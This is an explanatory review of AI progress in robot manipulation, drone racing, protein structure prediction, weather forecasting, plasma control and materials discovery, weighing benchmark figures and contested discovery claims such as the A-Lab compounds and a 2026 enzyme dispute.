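Robots advanced in 2022 and 2023, but from a much lower starting point than language models, and handling objects in an ordinary home is still one of the things AI does worst. A robot has to practise in real time, with a person there to pick up the objects it drops, whereas developers of a game-playing agent can run thousands of copies of the game at once and restart one whenever the agent fails.

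### Why physical skill lagged

The biggest constraint is data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People put text online for their own reasons, but hardly anyone records the movements and forces of their hands. Developers usually have to pay people to steer a robot through each task by remote control, or build a detailed simulation. Google spent 17 months collecting 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots for its RT-1 model of 2022, whereas Whisper's developers found 680,000 hours of transcribed speech already on the internet.

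Another difficulty is contact, which simulators reproduce poorly. When a gripper closes on a cup, a tiny difference in position or friction determines whether the cup lifts, slips or falls over. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Robots also have to react quickly. A chatbot can take several seconds to answer, but a moving arm needs several commands a second, which rules out many large networks.

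Errors also add up over a long task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the task nine times out of ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the robot gets one try at each. If a robot with a 95% success rate per try noticed every failure and could retry once with the same odds, it would succeed at each step 99.75% of the time and at the whole task 97.5% of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, although some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again.

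### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and the brain does it rather inefficiently. On this view, reasoning seems hard only because people are bad at it. The older skills feel effortless because they are unconscious, which also makes them hard to describe to a programmer.

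The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't be used to predict which problems will be hard. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, get little attention, so the famous examples are tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

The evolutionary explanation, that older skills are harder for machines, also fits recent results only in part. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient skill, yet machines were good at both before 2022. Rivière and Denain found that navigation is easier for robots than handling objects, even though animals moved around long before any of them used tools. Robots already deliver food and carry goods through warehouses commercially, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the lab. The amount of training data and the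 room for error seem to predict what robots will learn next better than the age of the skill does.

### Language models choose the steps

In 2022 Google tried to make up for the lack of robot data with the knowledge in a language model. But a language model has no information about what the robot can do. If asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has never used one.

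SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), restricts the choice to a list of short skills that the robot has already learned. It scores each one with

score = P(skill is a useful next step) × P(skill would succeed now)

The language model supplies the first probability, and a separate network supplies the second by estimating from the camera image how likely the skill is to work. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the feasibility estimates might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

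The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. Without the feasibility estimate, only 67% of the plans were correct. In a real office kitchen, the language model's planning declined less than the arm's execution, with correct plans falling to 81% and completed tasks to 60%.

RT-1 (December 2022) was an attempt to improve control of the arm. It is a small transformer that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces a movement three times a second, dividing each part of the movement into 256 bins much as Gato did. PaLM-E (March 2023) enlarged the planner instead. It fed images into the PaLM language model alongside the words, had 562 billion weights in total, and wrote plans that smaller models such as RT-1 carried out. The PaLM-E paper describes successful runs of complete jobs in a real kitchen but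 gives no success rate for them.

RT-2 (July 2023) merged the planner and the controller. Google fine-tuned a model trained on web images and text, using RT-1's demonstrations mixed with some of the original web data. RT-2 writes each action as a string of eight whole numbers. One determines whether to stop, six set how the hand moves and turns, and one sets the gripper. Because actions are written as text, the same network can use what it learned from the web to choose them. For example, the robot reached for a toy dinosaur when told to pick up the extinct animal.

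| System | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Over 200 instructions from its training | 97% |
| RT-1 | New instructions | 76% |
| RT-1 | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% |
| RT-2 | New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 62% |

The 76% and the 32% are both scores on "unseen" tasks, but the new instructions mostly recombined actions and objects from RT-1's training. RT-2 outperformed RT-1 mainly on unfamiliar tasks, and the two did about equally well on familiar ones. Google ran about 3,000 real-world trials for RT-1 and 6,000 for RT-2, which is a lot for robotics, but it used its own robots and chose the tests itself. The web data helped RT-2 select what to reach for but did not add any new movements. The largest version needed multiple cloud chips to produce one to three commands a second.

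### Pooling data from many robots

No single laboratory had enough demonstrations, so in October 2023 Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories combined theirs. The collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. RT-1 trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, in relative terms, than the models that laboratories with small datasets had built for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, pooling did not improve the small RT-1 network but did improve the much larger RT-2.

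The researchers also tested Google's robot on tasks that only a different robot had demonstrated. RT-2 succeeded at 27% of them when trained on Google's data alone and at 76% when trained on the pooled data. This is much clearer evidence of transfer than anything in Gato's tests, but the transfer was again between similar tasks, since they all involved arms moving objects.

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, used the robot itself as a cheaper source of data. RoboCat uses Gato's design, but it receives a picture of the finished task instead of an instruction. This makes every recording useful, even one of a failed attempt, because its last frame can serve as the goal that the robot did reach.

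To learn a new task, RoboCat first needs 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations. The developers fine-tune a copy of the model on these and let it practise alone. They then add the demonstrations and the practice recordings to the training data and train the general model again. This retraining is necessary because the fine-tuned copy may get worse at its old tasks.

A robot that practises alone must detect whether it has succeeded and then put everything back. Bousmalis and colleagues trained a network on labelled videos to recognise success. For resetting, they paired tasks that undo each other. Taking an object out of its slot, for example, prepares the table for inserting it again.

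RoboCat covered 253 tasks, 240 in general training and 13 through fine-tuning. Many were variations on lifting, stacking and inserting. Google DeepMind reported that an early version succeeded 36% of the time on new tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and that a later version with more varied training more than doubled that rate. Using a three-fingered hand absent from its general training, RoboCat picked up gears 86% of the time after 1,000 demonstrations. However, the robots worked at tabletops in standard cages, and the experiments included only one round of self-improvement.

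### A drone that learned one skill

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, could only race, but it raced extremely well. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, describes how it learned to fly a course of seven gates by trial and error in simulation, in about an hour on a single workstation. The researchers then flew it briefly on the real course, measured how its motion and camera readings differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation, and trained it further.

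In June 2022 Swift raced Alex Vanover and Thomas Bitmatta, both world champions of international leagues, and Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss national champion. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper, 15 of 25 in all. It also flew the fastest race, about half a second faster than the best human time.

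Swift won 15 of its 25 races, but a drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least that many about a fifth of the time, so the win count is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. Swift also set the fastest time, which is better evidence that it was quicker. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent or a gate, and in the other two it flew more slowly.

Swift carried its own camera, motion sensors and computer, and used no outside tracking system during the race. It reacted faster than a person can and could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, although its camera was slower than the pilots' cameras. It had to be retrained for each new course layout, a change in lighting could have disrupted its vision system, and it couldn't resume a race after a crash, whereas human pilots sometimes can.

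Simulation worked so well here partly because a drone in flight touches nothing. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology that relied on a single camera beat human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, so autonomous drones' wins over champions were not limited to the hall where Swift raced.

### Robot models of 2025 and 2026

RT-2's approach of using a pretrained vision-language model to control a robot has become standard. Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models. The best known come from the American company Physical Intelligence, which released π0 in 2024 and π0.5 and π0.6 in 2025. To get around RT-2's slowness, π0 produces about a second of smooth movement at a time by refining random noise, much as an image generator does.

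The company trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and says the model can tidy bedrooms in homes that weren't in that data. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the published evidence, note that the robot often fails on the first try. The company reports a 95% success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. On deliberately difficult tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, its robots averaged about 52%.

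Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, also from 2025, build on Gemini. A robot running version 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. No robot had attempted the harder job of connecting the cables inside the case, according to Rivière and Denain.

Much of what the public sees of these systems is video. A video shows that the robot did the task once, but not how many attempts came before. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, by the same calculation as pass@k for computer programs. Videos also rarely show whether the robot had trained on the same lock or shirt. Rivière and Denain advise viewers to assume that a skill does not transfer unless the developers demonstrate that it does.

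Robots do achieve high success rates in narrow jobs. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and warehouse robots that pick and move goods exceed 99%, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed. The napkins were all much alike, and operators can arrange a warehouse around its robots, whereas a home changes every day.

### Tests by outsiders

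Independent tests of robots in unfamiliar homes are still scarce, and Physical Intelligence's results in new homes come from its own tests. The nearest substitute is *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. This is a sound way to rank models, but it doesn't measure how often the best one would succeed in an unfamiliar home. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that RoboArena also used only one type of robot.

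Tests that do give success rates show that robots still fail often. *SAFE* (2025) reports that most leading models succeed 30% to 60% of the time on real robots when given unfamiliar instructions without further training. China Daily (2026) reported in January that a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI led RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tasks on real robots, with a success rate of 50.33%. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), an October 2026 benchmark of everyday physical understanding, no model, including π0.5, exceeded 30% on any task. Models with quite different designs also tended to fail in the same ways, which suggests a weakness in the data or the general approach.

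Pretraining does seem to help with unfamiliar objects. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the score of ACT, a model without pretraining, fell from 86% to about 12% at cleaning dishes when the dishes were new to it. Pretrained models such as π0 barely declined.

### Where the 12% figure comes from

The most frequently quoted figure is a success rate of only 12% for robots on "real household tasks". It appears in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the longer report, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats it in nearly the same words as evidence about the physical world.

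The full report traces the figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, and describes the benchmark correctly. The tasks are "real" in that they come from surveys of what people want robots to do. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes 50 tasks, such as cooking a hot dog, in which a simulated two-armed robot moves from room to room. The tasks take 6.6 minutes on average.

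The 12% is also only the winning team's score. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives that team 12.4% on the hidden test, which at ten attempts per task means 62 complete successes in 500. Several other entries scored zero. With partial credit for the goals it achieved, the winner scored 26%. Every entrant could train on 200 human demonstrations of each task, so the figure doesn't measure how well robots do chores that are new to them.

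It is out of date as well. In November 2026 the organisers announced the results of the second challenge, which had 100 tasks and a tighter time limit. The winner, a team called The North Star, completed 48.2% of its attempts. A team of the same name had managed 7.6% the year before. Half the tasks were new, so the two years' winning scores are not directly comparable, but He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, report how their second-placed system did on the original 50 tasks:

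| Entry | Tasks | Test | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 2025's 50 | Hidden | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner | All 100 | Hidden | 48.2% |
| 2025 winner | 2025's 50 | Public | 11.2% |
| 2026 runner-up | 2025's 50 | Public | 38.1% |

The last two rows are directly comparable, except that the time limit was stricter in 2026. Success on the same tasks more than tripled in a year. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% on these tasks for another 2026 entry. That system's results varied widely between tasks. It cooked a brisket in seven out of ten attempts but never finished cleaning a patio.

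Much of the runner-up's improvement came from fitting the system to the competition. He and his colleagues started from a model that predicts future video as well as actions, an idea similar to DreamerV3's world model. With one set of weights for all 100 tasks, it succeeded 21.3% of the time. They then trained 17 add-ons for groups of tasks and four for skills such as opening and closing, and adjusted the settings for each task, which raised the average to 40.9%. The system scored 41.2% on the hidden test, so they had not merely tuned it to the public cases. But a robot given a chore outside the list would have none of that preparation.

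In the same paper, the success rate rose from 40.9% to 79.5% when He and colleagues picked the best past run for each test case. They label the higher figure as cherry-picked, but the maker of a promotional video is not obliged to disclose that it shows only highlights.

General language models have begun to compete with the specialised systems. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. The preparation and the attempt together averaged more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, while the people who recorded the demonstrations needed about six minutes.

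## Proteins, materials, weather and plasma control

A predicted protein shape, crystal or storm needs an experiment or observation to confirm it, unlike a new algorithm. Reports about AI in science often confuse three achievements. Prediction estimates something scientists already know how to measure, such as tomorrow's temperature. Proposal suggests an object nobody has recorded, such as a new compound. Confirmation shows that the object exists and has the claimed properties. By 2023, AI was very good at prediction, but several claims of discovery from the period looked weaker after specialists examined them.

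### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), and fewer than one known sequence in a thousand has an experimental structure.

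*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It first looks up similar proteins in other organisms. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one had to be offset by a change in the other. The network keeps a table of every pair of positions and repeatedly updates it, partly by considering positions in threes, because their distances constrain each other. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. Another part of the network then places the amino acids in space, and the network refines the result by running again with it as input.

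The main test was CASP14, a blind contest in 2020. Its organisers used structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so entrants could not have trained on the answers. To score a prediction, they lay it over the experimental structure and measure the distance d between matching points along the chain:

error = √(average of d²)

AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, when the worst-fitting 5% of points were left out. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 newer proteins with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the contest result was not just due to the choice of proteins. Two of the system's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

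### The confidence score and what the predictions leave out

AlphaFold 2 also rates its confidence in each amino acid's position from 0 to 100. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with crystal structures to see what those ratings are worth:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Share of positions more than 2 ångströms off |
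|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The score is a useful guide, but even in the top band, one position in ten is clearly off. Experiments have errors too, so Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed differently. Those structures differed by a median of 0.3 ångströms. They also checked the side chains, which stick out from the main chain and often carry out the protein's chemistry. About 7% of AlphaFold's side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2% in the crystal pairs.

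AlphaFold 2 does not account for drugs and other small molecules that bind to the protein, chemical modifications, or conditions such as temperature. It usually predicts one shape for a protein that may move between several. It is also much less accurate when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts proteins together with molecules such as drugs and DNA, which partly addresses the first limitation.

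In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. The number of predictions is a poor measure of their quality, since only 36% of amino acids in human proteins have a confidence score above 90. Many of the rest are in regions that have no fixed shape to predict. The predictions can also go out of date. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of 20,504 human entries, about 3%, conflicted with the June 2025 version of the sequence database they came from. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that made the two databases consistent again.

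### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Hill and Stein found that researchers kept depositing experimental protein structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. If predictions could replace experiments, that rate should have fallen. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, since over 60% of the deposits near the end of the study used data collected after the release. Hill and Stein caution that scientists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

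Laboratories use the predictions in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method for determining protein structures, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, and the easiest way to fill the gap is to start from a similar structure that has already been solved. Researchers can now start from an AlphaFold prediction instead. By the end of the study, an AlphaFold prediction was the reported starting model for over half of the crystal structures that had no similar solved structure, compared with about 10% of those that had one.

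*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) reports a more favorable result, that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. Google DeepMind cites this work as independent. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the analysis. The result is an association and may not be an effect of AlphaFold 2, since ambitious laboratories may both adopt new tools sooner and be more productive anyway.

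The two findings conflict less than they seem to. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were linked to papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold had raised the number of structures linked to those papers by 47%, then for every 100 structures deposited, those papers would have contributed about 14 without it instead of 20.5, and the total would have been about 93. AlphaFold would then have raised the field's output by only about 7%, which is easy to miss in a noisy trend.

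AlphaFold seems to have had more influence on which proteins scientists study. Sun and colleagues found that the share of experimental projects on novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without an earlier experimental structure grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no similar rise in early drug research by 2024, although their data are noisy and leave out much of companies' private work.

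### Forecasting the weather from past weather

Conventional forecasts come from a physics simulation that calculates how air, heat and moisture will move. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) instead learned from 39 years of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It represents the globe as a grid of about a million points, some 28 km apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. The network takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats its prediction as the current weather and repeats, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

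GraphCast connects points on the globe in a mesh with short and long links. The short links carry a storm's effects to neighbouring points, and the long ones let a change over the Pacific reach the calculation for Europe in a few steps. A forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip, while the rival model, HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, takes around an hour on a supercomputer.

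Lam and colleagues compared the two on 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead, using weather from 2018, which GraphCast had not trained on. GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 89.9% of them. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, at the two highest levels tested, which matter far less for most people's purposes than the lower atmosphere. Excluding the 200 comparisons at those levels raises GraphCast's share to 99.7%, which implies that it was significantly more accurate on only about a third of those 200.

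The comparison left out rainfall because the training records contain known rainfall errors. It also used GraphCast's grid, which is coarser than HRES's, so it did not measure any advantage HRES has in fine detail. Google's researchers ran the test, but the European centre has since run GraphCast and published the forecasts, so outsiders can check them against the actual weather.

### Why the extremes blur

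GraphCast's training penalises the square of each error, which favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing wind of 30 metres per second to that town and leaving 10 in the other. A forecaster who picks a town has no error half the time and an error of 20 in both towns the other half, so the average squared error is 200. One who predicts 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so the average squared error is 100. The second forecast scores better, but it never includes a wind of 30. Diffusion models generate pictures in small steps to avoid similar averaging.

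To test whether GraphCast won because its forecasts were blurrier, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount most improved each one's score. GraphCast still won on 88.0% of the comparisons, so blurring explains little of its lead on average error. That lead doesn't help a user who needs to know how strong a storm could get. GraphCast was also significantly better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones from 18 hours to 4.75 days ahead, but a forecast can get the path right and still give a wind speed that is too low.

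Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, addresses the blur by using diffusion to generate many sharp forecasts. In the example, about half of them would show the storm hitting one town and half the other, so a forecaster could see both the danger and its probability.

### AI forecasts in daily use

Weather services adopted the technique within about two years. The European centre began running its own AI model, AIFS, as an official forecast in February 2025, and in July added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a set of models built by fine-tuning GraphCast on its own data. NOAA said that a 16-day forecast needed 0.3% of the computing resources of its conventional model. It also reported better cyclone tracks at longer range but worse forecasts of cyclone strength, which fits the blurring problem. *Efficient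 fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes similar research using Canadian data.

Both services kept running their physics models alongside the AI models, which also depend on physics for their inputs. Satellites and weather stations don't measure every grid point, so a physics model fills the gaps to produce the starting state of each forecast. The same kind of calculation produced the 39 years of training records. AI has replaced the step that predicts next week's weather from today's, which used to take most of the forecasting time, but the rest of the system is largely unchanged.

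### Holding a plasma in place

DeepMind tested its fusion controller more directly, on the reactor itself. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep a plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas, away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained a network in simulation to control the 19 magnetic coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in a requested shape and position. The network then ran the real machine without further training, adjusting the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. It held several different shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. Engineers had previously designed separate controllers by hand for each new shape. The experiments lasted seconds at most and used one machine, and shaping the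 plasma is only one of the problems a fusion power station would have to solve. Within those limits, the evidence that the network can control a plasma is unusually strong, because a plasma that escapes control touches the wall and ends the experiment.

### Millions of proposed crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Amil Merchant and colleagues, describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system announced in November 2023 that proposes compounds. A program generates candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates each one's energy. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the most promising candidates, and its results become training data for the next round.

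The researchers call a crystal stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose a proposed compound AB has an energy of −0.9 units per atom, and A₃B and AB₃ each have −0.8. An equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃ has the same composition as AB and averages −0.8, so AB is stable by 0.1 units per atom. If AB's energy were −0.7, it would tend to break down into the other two.

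GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were calculated to be stable relative to previously known materials. About 380,000 remained stable when they were also compared with each other. Google DeepMind compared the discovery to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. By the last rounds, quantum calculations confirmed over 80% of the structures that the network picked. However, this figure measures agreement between two calculations, and a low energy doesn't show how to make a compound or what it would be useful for.

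Other laboratories had already independently made 736 of the 380,000 structures GNoME predicted. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but no evidence that GNoME led anyone to a new material, because those laboratories did not use it. The 736 also can't be used to calculate a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were trivial variations on known ones, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that rule out almost any practical use. They argued that a proposed compound should not be called a material until it has a demonstrated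 use. They still thought the overall approach was sound and expected the list to include some truly new compounds. Google DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that other laboratories had made.

The criticism weakens the claim of "discovery" more than it weakens the case for the method. A list of 380,000 plausible candidates can save a chemist time if someone sorts it.

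### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

On the same day as GNoME, a team at Berkeley presented the A-Lab, a laboratory that could make such compounds by itself (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Other software uses the pattern to identify the compounds present. If the target makes up too little of the product, another program suggests a different recipe.

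The A-Lab paper originally claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable, and thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the elements were mixed at random.

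### How a new compound can turn out to be an old one

The error can begin in the prediction. The calculations assume that each position in the crystal always holds the same element, because a random mixture is much harder to compute. They may then correctly find that an orderly arrangement of, say, magnesium and iron has low energy. But a furnace favours disorder, since what matters at high temperature is

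free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

and a random arrangement has more entropy. The two metals may end up sharing positions at random, and chemists may have known that mixture for decades.

The X-ray pattern should reveal the difference. In a simple row where atoms A and B alternate, some peaks in the pattern appear whether or not the atoms are in order, and others appear only if they are. Their strengths are roughly in proportion to

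peaks that always appear: (a + b)²

peaks that need order: (a − b)²

where a and b are the numbers of electrons in each atom. Magnesium has 12 and iron 26, so the ordering peaks should be (14/38)², or about 14%, as strong as the others, and their absence is a warning. Manganese has 25, so with manganese and iron the ratio is (1/51)², or about 0.04%, which an ordinary measurement can't detect.

If the software checks only the ordered version, most of the strong peaks match and it reports success. A chemist would look for the missing peaks and search the databases for disordered compounds with the same composition. If the ordering peaks were too weak to see, the chemist would need a different kind of measurement.

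One of the A-Lab's products, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, shows how easily a known material can be mistaken for a new compound because its formula looks new. ZnCr₂O₄ and ZnFe₂O₄ are well known and have the same crystal structure. Three units of the first and one of the second contain exactly the same atoms as two units of Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, so an ordinary blend of the two in that ratio would have the same formula.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, responded to the early criticism by saying that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that people could analyse the patterns better. In an *Author Correction* published in 2026, the team explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now refers to inorganic materials instead. The team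 removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, a clear case of contamination, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 successes by hand, judged four inconclusive and confirmed 36, which is 63% of the 57 targets.

Reviewers checked the new analysis, so it doesn't rest on the team's word alone. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the team, which counts 36 products as confirmed, and Leeman and colleagues, who think most were disordered versions of known compounds. In the correction, the team largely concedes its critics' point about novelty. The A-Lab's lasting result is that its robots ran for 17 days and made most of their target compounds, which is valuable for testing candidates but isn't the discovery of 41 materials.

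### The enzyme dispute of 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) and selected 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

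Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. The experiments suggested that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody has established what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said that they did not demonstrate gene editing. Share prices of gene-editing companies fell after the announcement, although the work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

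Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that more than a year earlier the group had found the associated RNA molecules, which Anthropic considers Claude's key contribution. The group had not published, but it had shared key findings with Claude, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

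Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and that the company acknowledged the enzyme was already known.

If Mestre's account is right, some scientists already knew about ART but it had not been published. Claude's search could still have found it independently, and a second sighting makes the pattern more likely to be real. It is harder to establish whether the search was independent, because outsiders can't inspect the training data and Anthropic's report did not give the precise prompts. One possible test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group shared its findings. If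 that model picked out the same pattern, leaked data could not be the reason. A failure would be much weaker evidence of a leak, because an older model might simply be worse at the search.

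## Whether the gains share a cause

A simple explanation for so many advances in two years would be that one method began to work in all these fields. The table shows how far that is true for 16 of the systems from 2022 and 2023.

| System | Network | What it learned to do | Training data | One set of weights for different tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Transformer | Predict tokens, then give answers people prefer | Text, then human preferences | Yes |
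| Whisper | Transformer | Predict tokens | Web audio with transcripts | Yes, three |
| AlphaCode | Transformer | Predict tokens | Code from GitHub and contests | No |
| VALL-E | Two transformers | Predict tokens | Audiobooks | No |
| MusicLM | Several transformers | Predict tokens | Music recordings | No |
| Gato | Transformer | Predict tokens | Specialist agents' play, text, images | Yes, about 600 |
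| RT-2 | Transformer | Predict tokens | Web images and text, robot demonstrations | Yes |
| Cicero | Transformer plus a planner | Predict tokens; win games | Human games and messages, self-play | No |
| AlphaTensor | Transformer plus search | Finish a game in few moves | Its own games, artificial examples | Only for different matrix sizes |
| DeepNash | Network without search | Win games | Self-play | No |
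| DreamerV3 | World model, critic and actor | Predict the game and earn rewards | Its own experience | No, retrained for each task |
| Swift | Small network | Fly a course quickly | Simulation, corrected by real flights | No, retrained for each course |
| Tokamak controller | Small network | Hold a plasma in shape | Simulation | No |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion network | Predict added noise | Captioned pictures | No |
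| GraphCast | Network on a mesh | Predict the next state of the weather | 39 years of weather records | No |
| GNoME | Network for crystals | Estimate a crystal's energy | Quantum-mechanical calculations | No |

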